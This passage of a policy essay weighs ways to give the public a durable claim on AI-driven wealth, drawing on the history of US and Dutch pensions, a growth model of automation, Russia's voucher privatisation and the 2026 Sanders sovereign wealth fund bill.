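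Even where a concession is necessary, it can be far too large. Europe gave power companies nearly all their permits for free, when many plants would have made money without any free permits. A government negotiating with AI companies could ask what a scheme would cost them and offer to cover only that loss. But the companies would have reason to exaggerate, and they know their costs better than the government does.

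Concessions also weaken the case for acting early. In the invented example from earlier, a durable early rule was worth 70 to ordinary people, and waiting was worth 10 + 90q, where q is the chance that they keep their leverage. Suppose the owners demand concessions that reduce the early rule's value to 55. The early rule then beats waiting only if q is below 1/2, instead of below 2/3. People who think their leverage is likely to disappear should still accept the concessions, particularly if the owners would ask for even more in a few years.

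That loss of leverage also makes a generous concession riskier than it was in 2005. The EU could stop giving electricity companies free permits in 2013 because it had as much power over them as before. If AI weakens governments and voters, they may be unable to withdraw a concession they meant to be temporary, unless it expires automatically.

Governments can also direct concessions mainly to the people who will pay higher prices. A second European carbon market, covering fuel for transport and buildings, will start in 2028 without any free permits. To make it acceptable, governments created a fund for vulnerable households and agreed to release extra permits if the price rises above €45 a tonne. Dwyer reports that ten countries, including Italy and Poland, asked the Commission in July 2026 to reconsider this market, and that the Commission did not. Nobody will know until the first bills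 arrive whether the people paying them will continue to support the market.

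## What happened to pensions promised when labour was strong

Around 1950, when American unions were close to their strongest, they began winning pensions that employers would still owe half a century later. By the time many of those pensions came due, the unions had lost much of their power. What happened to those pensions gives some idea of k, the chance in the earlier worked example that a promise survives after people lose their leverage.

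### A pension set by formula

A defined-benefit pension pays a monthly amount for life under a formula fixed in advance. The formula typically multiplies years of service by final salary and by a rate such as 1.5%. Someone who works for 40 years and has a final salary of $80,000 gets 40 × 1.5% × $80,000, or $48,000 a year. If the investments do badly or retirees live longer than expected, the employer has to cover the shortfall. In a defined-contribution plan, such as the American 401(k), the employer only pays into the worker's own account, and the worker bears those risks.

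An employer can freeze a pension plan, so workers keep the benefits they have earned but earn no more. If the employer freezes the plan after the same worker's twentieth year, when her salary is $40,000, her pension will be 20 × 1.5% × $40,000, or $12,000 a year. That is a quarter of the pension she expected, although she has worked half her career.

Her last 20 years no longer count toward her pension, which costs her $24,000 a year. She loses another $12,000 a year because her first 20 years now count at her mid-career salary instead of her final one. A new savings plan may replace some of this, but she has only 20 years left to build it up.

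### How unions won the pensions

In 1948 a federal appeals court ruled in the Inland Steel case that employers had to bargain over pensions. Early in 1950 the United Auto Workers struck Chrysler for more than three months, largely because the company offered pensions but would not set money aside to pay for them. That May, General Motors agreed to pensions, help with health insurance and wages that rose with the cost of living. In return it got a five-year contract and relief from yearly strikes.

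Workers who take part of their pay as a pension do the work decades before they collect, which exposes them to hold-up and to the company's failure. In December 1963 the carmaker Studebaker announced that it would close its factory in South Bend, Indiana. It had been paying into a pension fund since 1950, but the union had repeatedly won increases that also applied to past years of work, and the company was paying for these over decades. The fund could pay full pensions to about 3,600 retirees and workers aged 60 or over. Some 4,000 workers aged 40 to 59 got about 15% of the pension they had earned, and 2,900 others got nothing.

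An earlier failure at Packard had convinced Walter Reuther, the UAW's president, that members needed protection against default (Wooten 2001, *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business*). The union drew up a plan for pension insurance in the early 1960s, and Studebaker's closure gave it a chance to put the plan before Congress.

Congress did not pass the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) until 1974. According to Wooten, reformers overwhelmed both business and organised labour by rallying the media and public opinion. So although unions had won the pensions, much of the legal protection came from wider public pressure.

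Under ERISA, employers must hold pension money in a trust, separate from the company's own assets, and keep adding to it. They may not reduce benefits workers have already earned. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied this ban even to a plan that had tightened its rules on which jobs retirees could take while drawing pensions. But the ban does not stop an employer from freezing a plan, and it does not cover state and city pensions. ERISA also created a public insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which takes over private plans that fail and pays benefits up to a legal limit.

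### Unions and pensions then and now

Union membership peaked at 34.2% of workers in 1945, according to *A Brief Examination of Union Membership Data* (Romero and Whittaker, 2023). The number of members kept growing until 1979, when it reached about 21 million. In 2025, about 10% of workers belonged to a union, and only 5.9% of those in the private sector did, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026).

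Pension coverage fell as labour weakened. The share of private-sector workers in a defined-benefit plan dropped from 38% in 1979 to 11% in 2017 (Employee Benefit Research Institute, 2019) and to 9% by March 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employee Benefits in the United States*, 2026). Over the same period, the share in defined-contribution plans rose from 17% to 49%, so many people exchanged a guaranteed income for savings they must manage themselves.

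Among state and local government workers, 75% still participate in a defined-benefit plan. Unions, which represent about a third of public-sector workers, probably helped preserve these plans, but governments, unlike companies, can also raise taxes and rarely go out of business. In the private sector, longer lives, foreign competition and the cost of complying with ERISA would have made these plans less attractive to employers even if unions had stayed strong.

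### How employers got out

Closing a pension plan to new staff meets the least resistance, because the people who lose haven't been hired yet. In 2007 the UAW agreed to contracts with the Detroit carmakers that ended traditional pensions for new workers. In 2023 the union struck for six weeks and demanded them back. It won larger contributions to workers' savings accounts but did not get the pensions back.

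A freeze goes further because it affects current staff. IBM closed its pension plan to new hires in 2005, and a year later announced that its existing American employees would stop earning benefits under it from 2008. The company expected to save up to $3 billion by 2010. It had made a profit of almost $8 billion in 2005, so it was not trying to escape bankruptcy.

Inflation can reduce the value of a promised pension. In 2011 Rhode Island suspended most yearly increases for retired state workers and teachers until the pension funds were healthier, and moved many current workers to a less generous plan. The changes reduced the state's pension shortfall by about $3 billion. No retiree's monthly cheque shrank, but a pension that never rises loses 39% of its purchasing power over 20 years of 2.5% inflation. Retirees and unions sued, and a 2015 settlement restored a small part of what they had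 lost.

Underfunding is harder for workers to notice. Bradley Belt, who then ran the PBGC, told Congress that United Airlines had put no cash into its pilots' plan from 2000 to 2004 (*Testimony of Bradley D. Belt*, 2005). This was legal because companies could count contributions from earlier years as credit and average the value of their plans' assets over five years, which hid a fall in the stock market. Under these rules, the US Airways pilots' plan counted as 94% funded, but it had only 33% of the money it needed when it ended.

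Congress had also passed a law in 2004 that let six major airlines pay about $1.3 billion less into their pension plans that year than they would otherwise have owed.

United ended its pension plans in bankruptcy in 2005, when they had about $7 billion to cover $16.8 billion in promised benefits. PBGC took on $6.6 billion of the shortfall, and more than 120,000 workers and retirees stood to lose the remaining $3.2 billion, an average of about $26,000 each. As a group they could expect to keep about 80% of what they had earned, but Belt warned that some would lose half or more. *Commercial Aviation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the combined loss to participants at United and US Airways at $5.3 billion.

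United later became profitable again, but PBGC, which insured the plans, says nobody can force the airline to take them back. PBGC had settled its claims on United for about $1.6 billion and passed some of that on to the plans' members.

### Detroit and the limits of a constitution

Michigan's constitution forbids the state and its cities to reduce pensions that public workers have already earned. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, the judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law overrode that protection. PBGC does not insure city pensions, so the retirees had no insurance against cuts either.

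In the 2014 settlement, most retired city workers lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future inflation increases. Some also had to repay interest that the city had credited to their savings accounts. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their full pensions but lost more than half of their future increases.

The pension cuts would have been much deeper without outside money. Charitable foundations, the state and supporters of the city's art museum pledged $816 million over 20 years, partly to keep the city from selling its art to pay creditors. If the retirees had rejected the deal, general city workers would have lost 27% of their pensions instead of 4.5%.

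Retirees did far worse on health care, for which the city had set aside almost nothing. It owed them an estimated $4.3 billion and settled the debt with notes worth about a tenth of that.

### How much people kept

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. From 1975 to 2024, employers filed to close 194,059 single-employer plans that had enough money to pay everything workers had earned, while PBGC took over 5,144 that did not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026). (A fully funded closure can still disappoint people. The worker in the example above would count as paid in full if she received her $12,000.)

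Most people in the failed plans also got what they had earned. PBGC (2019) studied 500 failed plans covering 1.14 million people with vested benefits, which workers keep even if they leave the company. Of these people, 84% received their vested benefits in full. The other 16% lost an average of 24%, and ten large plans, mostly at airlines and steel companies, accounted for 89% of the total reduction. Workers still employed when a plan failed were more likely than retirees to lose something, partly because the insurer does not fully cover recent benefit improvements. It also pays no inflation increases after a plan ends.

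PBGC's own finances looked weak for years. In 2005 Belt reported more than $60 billion of liabilities and just over $40 billion of assets. Congress then raised the yearly premium that employers pay from $19 per plan member in 2005 to $111 in 2026. Its investments also did well, and by 2025 the insurer's programme for single-employer plans had a surplus of $62.2 billion.

Its separate programme for multi-employer plans, which unions and groups of companies set up together, came much closer to failure. These plans cover many truck drivers and builders. The programme guarantees someone with 30 years of service at most $12,870 a year, a limit that does not rise with inflation, compared with $93,477 for a 65-year-old whose single-employer plan fails in 2026.

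In 2014 Congress let the most troubled multi-employer plans cut benefits that people had already earned, a major exception to ERISA's ban. Central States, a large plan for truck drivers and others, applied to make such cuts. Retirees protested, and the Treasury rejected the application in 2016. In 2021 Congress paid for a rescue, the first time the insurer had received taxpayers' money, according to the PBGC Office of Inspector General. Central States, which had been due to run out of money in 2025, received about $35.8 billion for its 357,056 members, PBGC announced, or roughly $100,000 each.

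By May 2026 the government had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 pension plans with 1.8 million members, enough to pay their full benefits through 2051. It had no legal duty to do this, since under ERISA the United States is not liable for the pension insurer's debts. The rescue was part of a larger pandemic law that passed the Senate by 50 votes to 49, so these retirees nearly went without it.

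### The Dutch alternative

Union membership has also fallen in the Netherlands, to about 15% of employees, yet roughly nine in ten employees still have a workplace pension. When employers and unions representing enough of an industry agree on a pension fund, the government can make it compulsory for every employer in that industry. A Dutch company therefore can't gain an advantage over local rivals by dropping its pension, as an American airline can.

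Dutch funds hold far more money relative to their promises than United's plans did, but they have no insurer like PBGC and can cut benefits that people have already earned. Dozens did so in 2013, after the financial crisis. The largest fund, for government and education workers, cut pensions by 0.5%, and a large fund for metalworkers cut them by 6.3%. People lost more because many funds gave few or no inflation increases for over a decade, while prices rose by roughly a fifth.

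A 2023 law requires Dutch pension funds to move by 2028 to a system in which contributions are fixed but pensions vary with investment returns. Most existing pensions will move too, and individual members have no right to refuse. The Dutch have kept nearly universal coverage and large funds but given up much of the certainty that a defined-benefit pension is supposed to provide.

### Which protections worked

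| Promise | Money set aside | Who stood behind it | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studebaker workers aged 40–59, 1964 | Some, but older members had first claim | Nobody | About 15% |
| United Airlines, 2005 | About 42% | PBGC, up to its limits | About 80% overall |
| Detroit general pensions, 2014 | Part | Nobody by law, though donors and the state helped | 95.5% before clawbacks, with no inflation increases |
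| Detroit retiree health care, 2014 | Almost none | Nobody | About 10% |
| Central States, 2022 | A small part | PBGC, then Congress | All of it |
| Dutch metalworkers, 2013 | Over 90% | Nobody | 93.7%, before losses to inflation |

Money held outside the employer's control protected people best when it was enough without outside help. Even United's badly underfunded plans supplied about $7 billion, slightly more than the insurer did. Detroit's retirees had similar claims to pensions and health care, but only the pensions had a fund, and donors and the state chose to add to it.

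The ban on cutting earned benefits worked well against employers that could afford to pay. It could not fund those benefits when an employer went bankrupt. Congress also made an exception to the ban when many multi-employer plans were failing. The ban never covered benefits that people expected to earn later, and employers have ended most of those.

Voters sometimes protected people who had no legal right to their pensions. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled against Ephram Nestor, who had paid into Social Security for 19 years and lost his pension when the government deported him as a former communist. The Court held that workers have no property right to future benefits, so Congress can reduce everyone's benefits at any time. It has raised the retirement age and taxed some benefits, but the programme still pays tens of millions of people, most of whom can vote.

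Other protections proved weak. Union contracts expired, and Michigan's constitutional protection for pensions did not bind a federal judge. At United, official funding figures did harm by reassuring workers while the money ran short. Inflation increases were often cut first, probably because retirees notice a smaller cheque sooner than one that buys less.

For benefits already earned, k seems fairly high, perhaps 0.8 or 0.9 if we loosely treat the share of benefits paid as a chance of survival. It was far lower for the promise that people could keep earning a pension under the same formula. A law that pays every adult a monthly income would resemble the second promise unless it also gave people a growing balance that nobody could take back.

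### If the guarantor needs people less

American workers lost much of their bargaining power after 1950, but they kept their votes, and the government still relied on their taxes. The pension record therefore shows what happens to promises when unions weaken, but not what would happen if the state also stopped needing people.

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) would be a poor model for a heavily automated economy. Its regular income comes from employers that still have pension plans, so automation could leave fewer companies paying premiums just as more plans failed. Insurance works best when failures are scattered, but by 2005 airlines accounted for 38% of claims from failed plans and had paid only 2.6% of all premiums. AI could affect many more industries at once.

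The insurer could then need a rescue like the one in 2021. An economy that had grown tenfold could easily afford it, since $78 billion is about a quarter of one percent of current annual output. But retirees got the 2021 money because Congress chose to pay, and a government with robots and AI revenue might feel less pressure to pay.

A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would be in a better position. If AI raised profits while destroying jobs, the fund would grow as people's wages fell, and it would not need money from Congress each year. But the state could take the fund itself.

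In 2010 Hungary's government told the roughly three million people with private pension accounts, worth about $14 billion in total, that anyone who kept one would stop earning a state pension. Nearly all of them gave up their accounts, and the government used the money to pay down debt and cover its spending. It won re-election in 2014. Hungarians still worked, paid taxes and voted, so a fund may be vulnerable even when its owners still have leverage.

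Suppose a well-funded promise has a 90% chance of surviving if votes still count and a 30% chance if they don't. If votes still count in half of the futures in which people lose their economic leverage, k is 0.6. By the earlier formula, waiting is better than committing early if the chance of keeping leverage is above about 55%. If k were 0.9, that chance would have to be above about 64%.

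## Guaranteed minimums and proportional shares

United Airlines promised its workers fixed pensions and then could not pay them in full. If it had promised them a percentage of its profits, it could always have kept that promise, but they would have received nothing in the years when it lost money. Anyone designing an entitlement to AI wealth has to make a similar choice between a guaranteed minimum and a proportional share.

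### What each one pays

A floor is a guaranteed minimum that leaves anything above it to be decided later. A proportional share is a claim to a fixed percentage of output, profit or capital, so its value rises and falls with them. In an economy that produces 100, a floor of 20 and a 20% share of output pay the same amount. If output doubles, the share pays 40 and the floor still pays 20.

| Output | Floor of 20 pays | 20% share pays | Whichever is greater | What owners then keep |
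|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

Under a floor, the owners carry all the risk. If output starts at 100 and the floor is 20, the owners must hand over 40% of output if it halves, but they keep 980 out of 1,000 if it grows tenfold. Under a share, both sides gain and lose in proportion to output. Promising people whichever is greater protects them in a slump and lets them gain from a boom, but the owners lose the extra profit that would have rewarded them for guaranteeing a floor.

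If the three outcomes are equally likely, the floor costs 20 on average, the share about 77, and whichever is greater 80. Adding the guarantee to the share therefore costs only about 3 more on average, but the whole extra cost falls due when output has halved and the owners can least afford it. A government could cover this by saving part of the share in good years, but only if the good years come first.

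Smaller promises can still combine a floor with a share. A floor of 20 or a 5% share, whichever is greater, would cost 30 on average, and the share would exceed the floor once output passed 400. A floor of 10 plus a 10% share would pay 15, 20 and 110. All these figures assume that the promise doesn't affect output, though owners who expect to give up a large share may invest less.

### What people would have to know now

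To set a guaranteed minimum, people have to decide what counts as a basic need. They may argue about whether a private room or a university education does, but they don't have to predict who will make money from AI. This is one reason minimums did well in the earlier analysis of decisions under uncertainty.

A share needs a defined total, and the people who pay it will try to make that total small. Winston Groom, who wrote the novel *Forrest Gump*, was due 3% of the film's net profits. The film took more than $650 million at the box office, but the studio's accounts showed a loss. An AI company could similarly report no profit for decades by spending its revenue on data centres.

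Taking the share in stock avoids some of this. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) quotes the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who argue that a company could then no longer report a profit to its shareholders and none to the tax authorities. Stock would give the public the same claim as other investors. But stock ties people to particular companies, while a share of national output would pay out no matter which companies succeeded. Only a government with the power to tax could pay such a share.

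The percentage also needs a justification. Current American proposals range from 1% to 50% of a company's stock, and neither figure is based on a calculation of what the public contributed. The economist Dean Baker has suggested replacing the corporate tax, now 21%, with a government stake of the same size. That figure has a clearer basis, because the government already collects about that fraction of taxable profits.

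Despite these difficulties, a share has one large advantage: it grows with the economy without having to be renegotiated. In an economy of 1,000, people with a 20% share would already have 200, while people with a guaranteed minimum of 20 would have to persuade the owners to pay more after losing most of the leverage they once had.

### Whether a minimum is enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that if everyone has enough, it doesn't matter morally that some have more. In one of his examples, ten people have 40 units of a resource and each needs five to live. If they divide it equally, each gets four and all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. A proportional share can also leave people without enough in a poor economy, since 20% of a small total output may not buy enough food.

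Frankfurt also thought that comparing ourselves with others distracts us from working out what we need. On this view, people with good housing, medical care and time for their families would have no complaint against an owner with a thousand times as much. A high enough floor would then be a complete answer.

Paula Casal objected in 2007 that a pure sufficiency view offers too little guidance once everyone has enough. If a government has money left over, it seems better to give it to someone just above the minimum than to a billionaire, but on this view there is no reason to prefer either. An economy that has grown tenfold would have a great deal left over after meeting everyone's minimum.

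The relational egalitarian Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the point of equality is for people to live together without some dominating others. Her theory allows large differences in income, as long as everybody has what they need to take part as an equal citizen and the rich can't turn their money into power. John Rawls was less willing to accept such differences, and rejected a welfare state that guarantees a decent minimum while a small class controls most productive property. He preferred to spread ownership widely from the start.

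The relational objection seems stronger than the complaint about leftover money. If owners can buy newspapers, fund politicians and decide which machines run, people living on a comfortable guaranteed minimum depend on those owners to maintain it. A 20% share wouldn't remove this problem either, because the owners would still have 800 out of 1,000. Limits on political spending, or voting rights over the machines, might do more for equal standing than a larger payment.

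### Why income might flow to computers and robots

A share is valuable only if it is a share of something that keeps earning income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a simple model to examine what will keep earning. In the model, production requires physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and cognitive work, which directs them. The two are complements because robots and instructions are useless without each other.

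People and AI both supply cognitive work. For now AI is mostly a tool that makes people's thinking more productive. Transformative AI, in this model, can perform every essential task alone, so it becomes a substitute for human work. One version of the model writes output as

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ),

where K is capital, S is cognitive work and θ is negative because they are complements. Capital's share of income is then α(K/Y)^θ.

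Suppose α is 1/2, θ is −1, and K and S both start at 1. Output is 1, and each factor earns half of it. If capital then doubles while cognitive work grows eightfold, output rises to 3.2 and capital's share rises to 80%. Machines are now scarce relative to cognitive work, so another robot adds far more to output than another copy of the software.

This is why income flows to the slowest-growing essential factor. As long as some essential tasks need people, human thought is scarce and earns a lasting share of income. Once AI can do everything, software can copy itself onto any available computer, but the computers still have to be built. Physical capital's share of income then approaches 100%, while human workers' share falls to zero. AI software's share eventually falls to zero too, although its owners may earn a great deal first.

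Only the policies that apply to the hardware therefore last. The table gives Growiec and colleagues' long-run results under full automation, with the money from each tax or permit sale paid out as a UBI.

| Policy | Effect on income inequality | Who owns the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Everyone |
| Tax on capital or computing power | Lower | Mostly the existing owners |
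| Sale of permits to build computers and robots | Lower | Mostly the existing owners |
| Tax on energy or land | Probably somewhat lower | Mostly the existing owners |
| Tax on consumption | Probably somewhat lower | Mostly the existing owners |
| Tax on AI services, such as a charge per token | None | Mostly the existing owners |

Universal basic capital (UBC) means giving everyone income-earning assets, with or without the right to sell them. UBC payments rise with the capital stock, while a universal basic income (UBI) keeps up only if the law ties it to something that grows. Growiec and colleagues suspect that a capital tax would give owners more reason to hide their assets, move them abroad, or lobby for the UBI to grow more slowly than their profits. Selling permits before anyone builds the machines would make evasion harder.

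The token tax comes last because it falls on the part of the economy whose share of income disappears. It could still reduce inequality during the transition, perhaps by more than a capital tax would, since ownership of AI companies is concentrated. The September bill to tax tokens and pay for jobs might therefore work well for some years and then run short of money.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions that AI remains under human control and that each factor earns roughly what it contributes. If one company had an AI model that no rival could match, it could charge far more than its costs, and a large share of income might continue to go to software. The economic model doesn't include land or energy, so the results for those taxes are informed guesses, and it makes no numerical forecasts.

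Growiec and colleagues assume that capital and cognitive work will grow at the same rate in the long run, which also conflicts with their main result. Under their formula, equal growth would keep capital's share constant. For the share to approach 100%, cognitive work has to keep growing faster than the machines. If robots became good at building more robots, the shortage of hardware might ease.

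Even taken as a rough guide, the model gives a reason not to hold stock only in the companies that train AI. A fund that also owned chip makers, data centres and robot factories would be safer.

### Control over the machines

A UBI fixed at 20% of national output and a fund that owns 20% of all companies might pay people similar amounts, but they would give people different powers if someone tried to stop the payments. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals from least to most by how much control over capital they give ordinary people, and each proposal has its own weakness.

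| Arrangement | What people control | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Donors change their minds |
| UBI | Their votes for the politicians who tax companies | A new law, or companies moving away |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for the politicians who oversee a large shareholder | A government that spends or misuses the fund |
| UBC | Their own shares, perhaps with votes | Confiscation, or selling too cheaply |
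| UBC with shut-off rights | Particular machines, which they can stop | Someone disabling the switches |

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for dividends or services. Its advantage over a tax is that it receives a company's dividends wherever the company operates or moves its headquarters. Trammell and Ho add that a fund voting millions of shares together may influence a company more than millions of people who each own a few shares and never vote.

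The last arrangement would give each citizen a device that could shut down or even destroy a piece of equipment. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly, but they include it because it would let people stop production as workers do when they strike. Hackers, extortionists and foreign armies could use the devices too, so it's hard to imagine a government connecting one to a power station.

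People who wanted control could also buy shares with their UBI. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might hand out capital anyway. First, people used to living on wages may save too little. Second, widely held capital protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, but individuals have little reason to buy shares for the benefit of others. Third, a large fund can invest more cheaply and get into deals that are closed to small savers.

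### Russia's vouchers

Growiec and colleagues say that people should not be able to sell or accumulate UBC holdings, because the holdings would then stop reducing inequality. By contrast, from late 1992 nearly every Russian citizen could get a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and either exchange it for shares in state companies or sell it for cash.

Prices rose about 26-fold that year, which wiped out most people's savings. Many people sold their vouchers immediately, and in 1993 a voucher sometimes sold for less than $10. Others entrusted theirs to investment funds, many of which collapsed. At mid-1994 voucher prices, all of Russian industry was worth about $12 billion, roughly as much as the American cereal maker Kellogg.

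A ban on sales would have stopped people from selling too cheaply, but it would not have made the shares safe. Workers and managers could buy 51% of their company on easy terms, and managers often ended up in control. Small outside shareholders had little protection from managers who diverted the profits, which is partly why the vouchers were so cheap. Many of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995 and 1996, when well-connected banks acquired stakes in big oil and metal companies for far less than the stakes were worth.

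A ban on selling shares also has drawbacks. Someone with two years to live would get almost nothing from a stake that might pay out for 50 years, and a family could not sell shares to pay for an operation. People could also get around the ban by borrowing against their future payments, unless the law prohibited that too. Trammell and Ho note that US law already bars people from borrowing against their Social Security.

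The economist John Roemer proposed a compromise in 1994. Each adult would receive coupons to buy shares in investment funds but could never exchange them for money. People could leave a badly run fund for another, and their coupons would return to the state when they died. New adults would also get coupons, whereas Russian children born after the 1992 cut-off date received no voucher.

### The Sanders bill

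The most ambitious American proposal for a proportional share is S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026. It applies to companies with annual sales of more than $200 million from AI data centres, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. This breadth is a strength by Growiec and colleagues' reasoning, because it includes the hardware.

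Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of its equity. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and hand them over, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. If the company later issued more stock, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the government a matching amount. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

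Seven commissioners would manage the shares in a new fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commissioners would choose representatives to sit on company boards, and these representatives could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit.

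The annual payout would be 5% of the fund's average market value, minus its running costs. The sponsor's summary, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

However, the bill only authorises Congress to spend this money. Congress would still have to pass a law releasing it, and could use it for health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. Without such a law, people's fallback would be zero even though the fund owned trillions of dollars of stock.

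It is also unclear where the cash would come from. AI companies don't typically pay dividends, as Avi-Yonah points out, so a fund that needed cash would have to keep selling shares until it had none left. The bill bars any payout that would require selling shares. If the companies paid dividends worth 0.5% of their value, the fund would collect $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. The commissioners could press for larger dividends, but that would leave the companies with less to invest.

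If the companies' value fell, people relying on the payout would bear part of the loss, because the payment would halve if the fund's value did. The bill has no guaranteed minimum to protect them from this. According to the sponsor's summary, the companies and not the government would bear the losses, and the Treasury would indeed have paid nothing for the shares.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

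### Smaller stakes

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, and had been discussing the idea with White House officials for more than a year.

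If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. Paying out 5% of that stake each year would give each American about $7 a year. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave up 5%, the payment would be only about $100. Such stakes could matter much more if the companies grew enormously, but for now the payments would be largely symbolic. Anthropic's October pledge of 5% of its shares to a fund is on a similar scale.

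President Trump has also spoken warmly of public stakes, telling reporters in June that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Vice President Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* reported in June 2026 that none yet existed. By July the administration had released no details of its talks with AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

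The government already owns stakes in Intel and other companies, including makers of quantum computers, but these stakes give citizens no personal claim on the returns.

### Whether the courts would allow it

The Congressional Research Service expects that if S. 4825 became law, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation, and that calling the transfer a tax doesn't exempt it, because the government could then seize half of anyone's house by calling that a tax too.

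The post's argument relies partly on the government gaining control of the companies as well as income from them. Non-voting shares would weaken that argument, though a court might still see taking them as confiscation. They would also remove one of Sanders's main reasons for the bill.

A second objection concerns Congress's power to tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, so under a direct tax Mississippi would owe as much per resident as California, even if it had far fewer AI shareholders. The bill calls its levy an excise tax on an activity, which would avoid this rule, but opponents could argue that it taxes ownership. As a law review's *Foreword* (2026) explains, the question of whether Congress can tax wealth lay behind *Moore v. United States*, a 2024 case about taxing gains that investors had not yet received. The Supreme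 Court upheld the tax without settling that question.

A voluntary donation like OpenAI's would avoid both objections, so small stakes may be quicker to obtain this way and harder to overturn. But each company would decide how much it gives.

### The economic and political objections

Sanders's first argument for the bill is that AI companies trained their models on everyone's work. The Volokh Conspiracy post replies that nearly every product, including houses and refrigerators, builds on other people's knowledge, and that writers whose work a company used illegally should sue for damages. A payment to every American would not compensate those writers specifically. These are good objections to treating the payout as a debt for training data, but they are weaker against the argument that people will need an income when they can no longer earn wages.

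Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the bill could reach Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, whose shares many Americans own through their pensions. Someone with $100,000 of these shares in a retirement account might lose up to half of that amount and receive $1,000 a year in return. People with no investments would gain. Axios also doubts that a large technology company could cleanly separate its AI business from the rest.

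The sales threshold creates a cliff. A company with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its equity. Some start-up investors would put their money elsewhere, knowing that success would cost them half their stake.

An earlier worry was that a government owning today's leading companies would protect them from newcomers. The bill partly addresses this by also giving the fund half of any newcomer that grows large enough. But a fund that owned half of every competitor would lose little if they all stopped competing and raised their prices. The bill forbids the commissioners to coordinate rivals' behaviour, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban if the fund's representatives on every board had the same instructions.

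Sanders based the bill on an academic proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, which Avi-Yonah criticises for giving the public only limited rights to govern AI companies. He would prefer a "golden share", a special share that carries control rights, because he considers regulation more important than revenue. The bill partly meets this objection, since it would give the government half of the voting shares and seats on company boards. Avi-Yonah also warns that if AI caused serious harm, voters might blame the government because it part-owned the companies.

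The Volokh Conspiracy post asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want someone like Trump to control the AI industry. The question applies to both parties. In *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, Mueller (2026) reported in October that progressives, looking ahead to the 2028 election, were already considering how to use government stakes in private companies for their own goals. Shares held in citizens' own names would be harder for either party to use this way, particularly if each citizen could decide how to vote them.

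## Choosing the unit in which an entitlement is paid

A law can promise people the same value in dollars, loaves of bread or hours of computing, and the choice of unit makes no difference on the day the law passes. Suppose every adult gets a payment equal to 20% of average income, and the law raises it only with prices. If real incomes grow by 10% a year for 25 years, they will be almost eleven times as high. The payment will still buy the same goods, but it will have fallen to about 1.8% of average income. Even at 2% growth, which is closer to the usual rate in rich countries, it would fall to about 12%.

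The table shows how the payment would fare in four units if incomes grew by 10% a year and prices by 2.5%.

| The law raises the payment with | What it buys after 25 years (100 at the start) | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is a fixed sum of money | 54 | 1.0% |
| Prices | 100 | 1.8% |
| Wages, if they outpace prices by 2% a year | 164 | 3.0% |
| Average income | 1,083 | 20% |

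### Money and corn

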